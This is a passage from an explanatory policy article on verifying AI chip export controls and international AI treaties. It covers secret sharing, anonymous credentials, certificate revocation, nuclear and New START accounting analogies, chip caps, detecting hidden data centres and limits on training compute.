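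The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to split a secret in 1979. To split the secret 7, someone picks a random slope, say 5, and draws the line *y* = 7 + 5*x*. BIS, the ministry and the auditor receive the line's heights at *x* = 1, 2 and 3, which are 12, 17 and 22. BIS cannot work out the secret from 12 alone, because a line from any starting height could pass through that point. With the ministry's 17, it can see that the line rises by 5 at each step and follow it back to 7 at *x* = 0. Real systems use very large numbers and remainders, and each authority does part of the decryption so that nobody reassembles the secret.

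The issuer records which chip receives each credential. Whenever a chip signs, it attaches its encrypted identity and proves that it encrypted the right one. BIS sees a pseudonym and the encrypted identity, which it can't read.

Suppose the 500 sold chips respond to the inspection over the internet from Shenzhen. BIS counts 10,000 pseudonyms, but the timing checks cannot confirm that 500 of the chips are in Malaysia. BIS asks the auditor to help open those 500 signatures, and the issuer matches the results to serial numbers. BIS can then identify the 500 chips without learning anything new about the other 9,500.

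If the buyer in Shenzhen keeps the chips offline, BIS has no signatures from them to open. Its 9,500 signatures all come from chips still in Malaysia. The authorities could find the 500 missing chips by opening every signature and comparing the results with the issuer's enrolment list, but this would identify 9,500 chips that were never diverted and, as in the sealed-list design, rely on a list of names. Smugglers have good reason to keep chips offline, so opening signatures is least useful against the most likely kind of diversion.

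BIS can partly solve this by using the same base name all year. The authorities can then open just the March signatures of the 500 codes that are missing in June. This works only for chips that have answered at least once, so it would not help with chips that a shell company sent to China straight from the warehouse.

The closest existing product is Enhanced Privacy ID, which Intel used to show that its processors had a genuine protected area for sensitive computing. It has no way to open a signature and reveal which chip made it. According to *Integrating Remote Attestation with Transport Layer Security* (2018), Intel did not publish the keys needed to check signatures, so anyone checking a signature had to send it to an Intel service, which reported whether it was genuine.

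Intel also limited who could link a processor's answers. *TruSDN* (2017), a paper on securing cloud networks, reports that Intel's processors accepted a base name only from checkers that the scheme's authority had certified. A similar rule for AI chips would let BIS count the chips but prevent a competitor from using pseudonyms to track them.

### Refusing one known chip

If investigators found an H200 in Shenzhen and learned its identity, Nvidia would already have most of what it needs to refuse that chip. Nvidia's *API Documentation* describes an online service that gives the current status of each device's certificate, and attestation results include that status and the reason for any revocation. Nvidia's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* advises users whose chip has a revoked certificate to stop using it and get a replacement. Intel's checker for Nvidia chips can run without sending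 their evidence to Nvidia, but it still gets the certificate status from Nvidia, so its users would also see a revocation.

A revoked chip would still work, and an owner in Shenzhen who never asked for an attestation might not notice the revocation. Nvidia could not use its monitoring software to switch the chip off, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs*, though the data might help show how the chip reached Shenzhen. Revocation would mainly stop the Malaysian company from counting the chip again and make it harder to rent to customers who check.

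Aarne and Petrie raise the possibility of chips that need a regularly renewed operating licence. An authority could refuse to renew the licence of a chip that was not at its registered location, and the chip would stop working. This is still a proposal, and it would require a registry.

Nvidia also has to know which certificates to revoke. If BIS knows only that 500 of the 10,000 chips are missing, Nvidia could revoke all 10,000 certificates, but that would also shut out the 9,500 chips that are where they should be. To shut out only the missing chips, someone first has to produce their identifiers, for example by opening the sealed list.

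Anonymous credentials can let a verifier revoke a device using one of its earlier signatures instead of its name. *CACTI* (2020), a paper about replacing CAPTCHAs, notes that Enhanced Privacy ID's revocation list works without anyone opening the signatures on it. BIS could therefore refuse a chip that had answered from too far away without learning its serial number. It could not do this for a chip that had never answered, because it would have no signature to single it out.

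Expiring credentials would also exclude chips that stay offline. *Remote Credential Management with Mutual Attestation for Trusted Execution Environments* (2018) describes a version in which the issuer regularly changes the group's public key and lets only members in good standing update their credentials. The 500 offline chips would miss the update and drop out of the group without anyone identifying them. But the issuer would have to check each chip's location during the update, or the sold chips could renew their credentials over the internet.

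### Leaks and subpoenas

Any secret record can leak, but the damage depends on who was keeping it. A thief would learn every customer's purchases from Nvidia's map, one company's from the Malaysian company's list, and nothing useful from BIS's file of 64-character codes. With joint opening, a thief would need the signatures and two authorities' shares, or could instead target the issuer's enrolment records.

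The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* objected to the 2025 bill on security grounds. A map or an opening key would also need protection, although stealing either would not give a thief control over any chip.

Investigators can also obtain a secret record legally, because BIS can issue subpoenas. If Nvidia promised to report only exceptions, the other 9,500 identities would be protected only as long as BIS did not demand them. The registry powers in the June 2026 version of the Chip Security Act would make such a demand easier. Huizenga's text also extends the Export Control Reform Act's confidentiality rules to the bill, but those rules restrict what the government discloses, so BIS could still collect the data.

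Congress or BIS could answer this objection by writing the limit into law or regulation. Leaving the list with the operator also helps, because BIS would have to ask the operator for it. An operator that wanted another licence would find it hard to refuse, but it would know that BIS had asked. With Nvidia's map, BIS might obtain the whole list without the operator finding out.

### Triggers that widen

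Cryptography can determine who must agree before anyone unseals an identity, but not why they agree. If BIS and the auditor agreed to open every signature every quarter, nothing in the cryptography would prevent it.

Chip owners have some reason to expect triggers to widen. Nvidia described its monitoring software as "opt-in" in December 2025, but it became compulsory for many foreign customers less than a year later. The Chip Security Act's reporting trigger also changed, from "credible information" of diversion in the May 2025 text to a failed check in the June 2026 text. The older trigger covered more kinds of diversion, but under the newer one a faulty network connection could be enough to require a report if the company did not fix it in time.

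A badly chosen trigger would reveal the identities of many chips whose owners had broken no rules. If BIS could demand the identity of every chip that missed a quarterly check made at a single moment, it would collect roughly 200 identities a year from an honest company that usually has about 54 chips out of action. If it waited a week before asking, most of the identities would belong to chips that had really failed.

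The licence could limit the number of names that BIS may request, or require the authorities to record every opening and notify the company. Notification matters most for joint opening, because two authorities can open a signature without involving the company. A company that holds its own sealed list already knows how many lines it has revealed.

### Who foreign buyers would trust

Even a well-chosen trigger would not reassure a buyer who distrusts whoever holds the names. When Nvidia announced its compulsory monitoring on 30 November 2026, it also announced a new vice president for global intelligence, who will report to the chief executive. The vice president's team has government experience and will work with the American intelligence community. This could help Nvidia find smugglers, but a Malaysian ministry might reasonably doubt that Nvidia would keep the names to itself.

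Resentment of the rules themselves could add to the distrust. Rudometkin, the sales executive whose company supplies Nvidia systems in Malaysia, told Martin that the November export rules risked "vilifying an entire region". Customers there who had passed background checks now faced another layer of compliance, and sealing their chips' identities would not remove it.

Malaysia's government might trust the system more if it held part of the opening key. Aarne and Petrie suggest a similar arrangement for hardware, in which countries that distrust each other could each build one of two processors that must agree before a chip's output goes through. Neither country could then use a hidden back door alone. Opening an identity could likewise require the consent of both BIS and the Malaysian ministry. However, the ministry could then block an investigation into a well-connected local company.

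If any two of BIS, the ministry and the auditor can open a signature, BIS and the auditor can do so over the ministry's objection, so Malaysia would probably insist on a say in choosing the auditor.

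## Verifying arms treaties and agreements on AI

Governments could also use chip counts and identities to check on one another. Suppose Malaysia joined a treaty capping the number of AI chips in each country, and the Malaysian company hid 500 chips from the inspectors. Malaysia would have broken the treaty, whichever manager hid them. The other governments would want the chips found and the total corrected, but could leave Malaysia to identify and punish the people involved.

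### Who answers for a breach

Export enforcement pursues people and firms, so BIS and prosecutors need to know who sold a chip and who shipped it. A treaty instead holds a state responsible. Under the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, a state is responsible for the acts of its officials and agencies, but usually not for those of private people unless it directs them or adopts their conduct as its own.

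A treaty can make governments responsible for private AI projects by requiring them to prevent such projects. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that each country refrain from building AI far more capable than humans and stop anyone else from building it within its borders. A government could then be in breach if a private company secretly ran such a project in its territory, even if no official knew. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants such development halted until it is safe.

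The *Corfu Channel* case (1949) is an extreme example of assigning responsibility without identifying the culprit. Mines in Albanian waters had damaged two British warships and killed 44 sailors. The International Court of Justice could not establish who laid them, but it held Albania responsible because nobody could have laid them without Albania's knowledge and Albania had not warned the ships.

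States can also agree to a lower standard of proof than criminal courts require. Missing chips alone would not be enough to convict the Malaysian company's managers of smuggling. But if the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, cannot verify that a country has kept its nuclear material out of weapons, its board may report the country to the UN Security Council without proving that any was diverted. Baker and colleagues point out that an AI treaty could likewise presume a violation when a country refuses to cooperate, or define the refusal as a violation.

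Inspectors might still need to know which state was responsible. If police seized AI chips in a country outside the treaty, the chips could have come from any member.

### Accounting for nuclear material

The IAEA mostly checks quantities. Plutonium in a tank has no serial number, and one kilogram is as useful to a bomb maker as another. Since the early 1970s, the agency has signed agreements with countries that have renounced nuclear weapons, under which each plant keeps accounts of its material and inspectors compare them with what is there. For each period, they calculate

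unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

If a plant starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 40 kg and ships 30 kg, it should have 110 kg left. If inspectors measure 109.5 kg, half a kilogram is unaccounted for, which might be due to theft or measurement error.

Measurement errors are a serious problem at large nuclear plants. The IAEA treats 8 kg of plutonium as a "significant quantity", roughly enough for a first bomb. A large reprocessing plant, which extracts plutonium from used reactor fuel, might handle 8,000 kg a year. A 1% error would be 80 kg, enough for about ten bombs.

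The agency therefore does not rely on the accounts alone. Inspectors measure a random sample of containers and close others with numbered seals. If a seal is intact at the next visit, they can accept the earlier measurement. Scher and colleagues cite agency figures of over 1,400 surveillance cameras and more than 23,000 seals worldwide. Inspectors can identify seals and the bundles of fuel rods that go into reactors by number, but individual kilograms of plutonium have no identifiers.

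This system exposed a false declaration by North Korea in 1992. North Korea had told the agency that it had separated a small amount of plutonium on a single occasion. Chemical analysis of samples indicated that it had done so several times and so probably had more plutonium than it had declared.

International Atomic Energy Agency safeguards failed to detect Iraq's secret uranium enrichment programme before the 1991 Gulf War. Inspectors regularly checked Iraq's declared reactor fuel at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, and the accounts balanced. At other sites, and in buildings at Tuwaitha the inspectors did not visit, Iraq was trying to enrich uranium that had never entered the accounts. The agency learned the programme's extent only after the war, when the Security Council gave inspectors much wider access.

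The IAEA drew up an additional protocol in 1997. Countries that accept it must disclose more and let inspectors visit more places. Inspectors can also wipe surfaces with cloths that pick up traces of enriched uranium. AI chips leave no such traces. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of comparisons between the two technologies, lists the difficulty of detecting chips, which are not radioactive, as one limit of the analogy.

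### Numbering missiles and bombers

New START, the US–Russian treaty that took effect in 2011, limited each country to 700 deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers and 1,550 warheads on them. Verification relied on a unique combination of letters and numbers for each missile and heavy bomber. The two governments exchanged full lists twice a year and notified each other of changes in between.

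Each side could carry out up to 18 inspections a year. An inspector at a Russian base could read a missile's identifier and check it against the declared list. If the identifier was not listed, or was listed at another base, the inspector had evidence of a violation without counting any other missile. The two countries carried out 328 inspections before pausing them in March 2020 because of the pandemic.

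Neither government publicly reported finding a hidden missile under the treaty. That could mean the inspections deterred cheating, nobody tried it, or inspectors missed it. Hiding many missiles would have been hard, because the two countries had fewer than 1,500 deployed missiles and bombers between them and satellites watched the silos and submarine bases.

The identifiers were less useful for verifying the warhead limit, because the warheads themselves had none. Inspectors had to choose one missile at a base, count the warheads on it and compare the result with the number Russia had declared for it. Warheads in storage did not count towards the limit.

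Identifiers also could not settle a dispute about what a weapon could do. From 2018, Russia complained that it could not confirm that the United States had made some submarine launch tubes and B-52 bombers unusable for nuclear weapons. Both governments knew which tubes and bombers were in dispute, but Russia wanted proof that they had lost their nuclear capability.

The system also depended on access. Russia barred inspections in August 2022 and suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023, after which the exchange of lists stopped. American officials later said Russia might have slightly exceeded the warhead limit for part of 2024, but they could no longer check. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 with nothing to replace it.

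### A cap on the number of chips

Inspectors can count and number AI chips, as they can missiles. The chips are also interchangeable, like plutonium, because one H200 can do the same work as any other. An AI treaty could therefore borrow from the systems used to verify agreements on both missiles and plutonium.

If a treaty limited a country to one million H200s, an anonymous count could not verify that it had complied. The Malaysian company has a reason to overstate how many chips it still has under its export licence, and pseudonyms prevent that by exposing any chip that answers twice. But a government subject to a treaty limit has a reason to understate the number. It could switch off 200,000 extra chips during the count, and the inspectors would receive exactly one million valid pseudonyms. An aggregate proof that at least one million chips had answered would be true, but it would not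 rule out others.

New START's identifiers let inspectors check a limit without counting everything at once. Steve Fetter and Thomas Garwin explained in 1989 that tagging every permitted weapon turns a limit on the number of weapons into a ban on untagged ones, so a single untagged weapon is a violation.

Tags for chips could be anonymous. The treaty's administrators would issue one million credentials to the country's chips and no more. Any chip that inspectors came across would have to prove that it had a credential, without revealing which one. The government could choose which chips to enrol, since the limit applies to the total.

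If a government copied a declared chip's credential into a hidden chip, inspectors would notice the repeated pseudonym only if both chips answered and they used the same base name for the declared sites and for any chips found elsewhere.

Replacing old chips would be straightforward as long as they still worked. Before destroying a chip, inspectors could have it sign a final message and use that signature to refuse its credential in future. The government could then receive a new credential for the replacement. If a chip could no longer sign, inspectors would have to identify it by its label.

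### Hidden data centres and the global balance

A ban on undeclared data centres is harder to verify because a hidden chip does not answer inspectors. Like the IAEA in Iraq, they could find that every declared site was in order and miss the sites that mattered. But if they know how many chips manufacturers have made, they can calculate how many might be hidden:

unaccounted for = produced − declared − retired

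*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) gives a rough idea of how many advanced AI chips can be traced today. It uses estimates by the research group Epoch AI that the world has 20.2 million of these chips and that 15.7 million can be traced to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, Epoch attributes about 1.1 million to China and 3.4 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further research could trace many of these, leaving about a million unaccounted for.

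No government currently has to declare its chips to an inspector, even if the chips can be traced to their owners. Suppose that under a treaty governments declared 18.9 million chips and proved that they had destroyed another 300,000. Subtracting both from the total of 20.2 million would leave 1.0 million chips unaccounted for, enough for 100 hidden data centres with 10,000 chips each.

This calculation requires reliable totals but not the identity of any chip. Production is the easiest total to check because few companies are involved. TSMC makes nearly all the most advanced processors, and three companies make the high-speed memory that goes with them. Inspectors could check the processor figures against the memory figures, since each chip model needs a fixed amount of memory. They could also count chips as they left the factory. Under a 1987 treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles,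 American and Soviet inspectors watched the gates of former missile plants and could weigh or X-ray vehicles large enough to carry a banned missile.

Past production would be harder to establish. South Africa secretly built and dismantled six nuclear weapons before joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991, and IAEA inspectors had to use years of operating records to work out how much enriched uranium the country had made. Chip companies' sales records should be easier to reconstruct, although Aarne and Petrie warn that companies under government pressure could falsify them.

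If the production estimate were 1% too high, about 200,000 chips that never existed would appear to be missing. At the Illinois supercomputer's failure rate of 0.45% a year, about 90,000 of the world's chips would fail annually, and any that owners threw away without a record would also appear to be missing. Scher and colleagues would therefore count a broken chip as a working one until inspectors certified its destruction. Inspectors would also need a separate balance for each chip model, or a country could declare 100,000 old chips in place of 100,000 new ones.

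Two allied countries could also make the gap look smaller than it was by each declaring the same 200,000 chips. This would raise the total by 200,000 and conceal as many undeclared chips. Pseudonyms could prevent this if all countries used the same base name on the same day and each chip had only one credential. But separate national issuers might each give the same chip a credential, so either a single issuer would have to recognise device keys at enrolment, or the national issuers would have to compare their lists.

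To find out which country has the missing chips, inspectors need to know how many chips each country has imported and exported, because a global balance does not show this. The IAEA compares one country's report of a nuclear shipment with the other's report of its arrival, and an AI treaty could compare reported chip quantities in the same way. If someone smuggled chips out of Malaysia, the gap would appear in Malaysia's balance, and Malaysia would have to explain it.

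### Finding the missing chips

Inspectors would have to look for the hidden data centres by other means. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably find sites that use more than 10 megawatts, or about 10,000 H100s, because of their unusually large cooling equipment. An experimental program for spotting data centres in satellite images found every site above that size in its test sample and missed all four smaller ones. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same sort of cooling units as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits into a 12-metre container.

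Electricity records have a similar weakness, since a constant 10-megawatt load is noticeable but could also belong to a factory or a cryptocurrency mine. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that a government that actively concealed its sites might be able to hide even 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. The balance would help by showing whether enough chips were missing to equip such a site.

Suppose a whistleblower leads inspectors to 4,000 H200s in a disused cold store. The government claims they are spares from a declared data centre 40 kilometres away. If the inspectors have only totals, they cannot tell whether these chips are among the 18.9 million governments have declared or the million that are missing. They would have to count the chips at the declared site before anyone could move chips in or out.

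If the treaty had a list of identities, the inspectors could look up a few of the 4,000 chips. If the list were sealed, the government could open just those entries. An anonymous credential would also work if the issuer had enrolled each site's chips as a separate group. A chip from the declared data centre could then prove which site it belonged to, and the inspectors would know that the government had moved it without telling them. A chip with no credential would be undeclared.

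A hidden chip might be switched off, or someone might have deleted its credential. To deal with this, a treaty could presume that any chip without a valid credential is undeclared, if governments agreed to that rule in advance.

The credential would show only that the chips in the cold store were undeclared. Inspectors would need each chip's device key and the records of who bought it to find out how the chips got there. Knowing the route would matter a lot if they suspected a leak from a factory or another country, because the same route might have supplied other hidden sites.

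### Limits on training at declared sites

A treaty might allow data centres to operate but limit the computing used to train any single model. Scher and colleagues propose banning training runs above 10^24 operations and requiring approval for those above 10^22. Training Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 38 times the upper limit.

Knowing which chips are at a site reveals nothing about what they are doing. Inspectors would need a property proof about the work itself, and they would need it for nearly all the chips' time. If a site's 10,000 H200s ran at 40% of their top speed, as in the earlier example of the ministry, together they would perform 4 × 10^18 operations a second. They could reach the 10^24 limit in

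10^24 ÷ (4 × 10^18) = 250,000 seconds

or about 69 hours. That is roughly 3% of a 90-day quarter, so the operator would have to account for at least 97% of the chips' time to rule out a banned training run.

Baker and colleagues describe several ways to check such accounts. Inspectors could rerun a sample of the declared work on a small group of chips that both sides trusted, and compare the operator's total with readings from power meters. Devices on the cables between chips could copy the data passing through and check that it matched the declared work. A confidential system would analyse the copies, so foreign inspectors would never see them.

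Inspectors do not need serial numbers to verify compliance, but they must be able to link each chip's records over the quarter. Otherwise an operator could submit one chip's innocent record twice and leave out another chip's banned work. A pseudonym for each chip that changed every quarter would be enough. The inspectors would also need a complete count of the chips in the building. A physical search could provide this better than signatures, because the operator might leave out some chips' signatures.

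A developer could evade a limit on training at one site by spreading a run over many small sites. Scher and colleagues would therefore require governments to declare any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s. They calculate that 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10^22 operations and two years to reach 10^24. Some chips would legally remain outside the register, so even perfect records would not account for every chip in the world.

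### A pause

Under a full pause, governments would switch off their chips, so neither device keys nor anonymous credentials would help after the shutdown. Inspectors would have to rely on older methods: counting the chips, closing the racks or rooms with uniquely numbered seals, installing cameras and watching the power meters. If the seals were unbroken at the next visit, the earlier count would still be valid, so the chips would not need individual identities.

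Koopmanschap and Barten consider shutdown the most reliable fallback for declared sites because an inspector can cut the power to a whole building from one place. But missing a hidden site would matter more under a pause, because even a modest secret project could gain a lead if everyone else had stopped. A government would therefore want the global balance to be as close to zero as possible before it agreed to switch off its own chips.

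Most proposals would permit some computing to continue. Scher and colleagues would let people keep using existing AI models but prohibit training much more capable ones. Inspectors would then have to distinguish between the two kinds of work, as they would under a limit on training. If they could not do so with enough confidence, the operator would have to switch off the chips.

The draft treaty would also restrict research into better training methods. Researchers can do some of this work with a notebook and a few chips, so counting chips would not reveal it. Verification would rely on interviews and whistleblowers.

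### Where recent proposals agree and differ

No treaty currently limits AI chips or training. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (Wu, 2026), an Associated Press report, describes a September 2026 agreement to create a channel for discussing AI incidents, with talks planned for November. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported in late November that the two presidents wanted humans involved in major military decisions but that neither government had explained how this would work.

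Counting or identifying data-centre chips would do little to verify that promise. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford-led report, rate the verifiability of rules on AI weapons as "very limited" today and still "limited" after five years of serious work. They consider rules on computing in data centres unverifiable today but verifiable within the same five years.

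Most researchers who have planned such a system want a record of where chips are. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals from 2024 and 2025 and found that seven included a registry of chip locations and seven used inspectors on site. Only four relied on verification features built into the chips. According to Ansari, the proposal without a location registry still includes a supply registry based on serial numbers.

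The proposals differ on who would keep the records and how soon chips could help verify them. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes beginning with American allies and leaving out China.

| Proposal | Record of chips | Features built into chips |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Governments list the location, type, quantity and, where available, serial numbers of chips in groups above the limit of 16 H100s, and update the list every 90 days | Developed later, while inspectors and cameras do the work |
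| Belfield | Companies report sales and transfers of chips with unique identifiers | Required after the registry and random audits are in place |
| Aarne and Petrie | An international body registers chips, data centres and chip factories | Central to the system, through an extra processor that checks or enforces rules |
| Baker and colleagues | Production tracking and a location registry | One of six separate sources of evidence |

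Belfield thinks a registry could start with reports from six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. That would be quick to set up, but it would not include chips that Huawei designs and has made in China, so it could not support a balance between the United States and China. Scher and colleagues would have governments report instead. A government could leave chips off its list, so inspectors would have to compare the list with factory records.

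Aarne and Petrie want a chip registry partly so that other countries know whom to penalise for a breach. They expect that a census could cover a very high share of existing chips because a few multinational companies own most of them. They would probably exempt gaming chips, because intelligence agencies and inspectors would soon notice a government or large company using them on a large scale, and there are probably too few for anyone to build up a dangerous stockpile.

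Governments might more easily accept a record that reveals less. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) compares sending inspectors to count chips on site with having the chips report their own locations. Inspections could start immediately but would require access to the buildings. Remote reports might reveal only the general area, which could suit a government with a secret military site, but they would require much better protection for the device key.

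Scher and Thiergart also argue that inspectors should mainly follow chips from the factory rather than search for hidden data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten think verification is most likely to fail at hidden sites, but the two positions are compatible. If inspectors tracked every new chip, they would need to search only for chips hidden before the treaty began. Those chips would become less useful as newer ones replaced them, although better training methods could let people do more with old hardware.

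The sharpest disagreement is over how much to trust the chips. Under US export rules, BIS can rely on Nvidia's certificate that a device key is genuine. Under a treaty, Chinese inspectors would have to trust an American company that Washington could order to issue false certificates. American inspectors would have the same problem with Huawei. Baker and colleagues list untrusted suppliers among the severe security problems with built-in features, so they would combine these features with outside devices, interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence. Any one of these might fail without exposing the whole system to cheating.

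Aarne and Petrie would address the problem during manufacturing. Representatives of rival countries would watch the factories and thoroughly test a random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in 1,000. A manufacturer that slipped 1,000 compromised devices past the earlier checks would have a 63% chance of being caught by this sampling. The IAEA has less need for such measures because it brings its own seals.

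Chinese and Western researchers have begun to look for methods that both governments might accept. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 24 November 2026) describes three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure. It does not present any of them as ready to adopt, and it calls for more joint research and testing.

Records and inspectors are more practical at first because secure features built into chips would take longer to develop. Scher and colleagues think development would take another two to five years. They think owners could then add the features to existing chips in another year or two, if inspectors were already tracking those chips. Ansari is less optimistic about deployment, citing an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and four more years before enough chips had the features. Ansari considers a registry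 achievable much sooner and compares it to nuclear accounting, although a list that tracks each chip from the factory to its destruction is more like New START.
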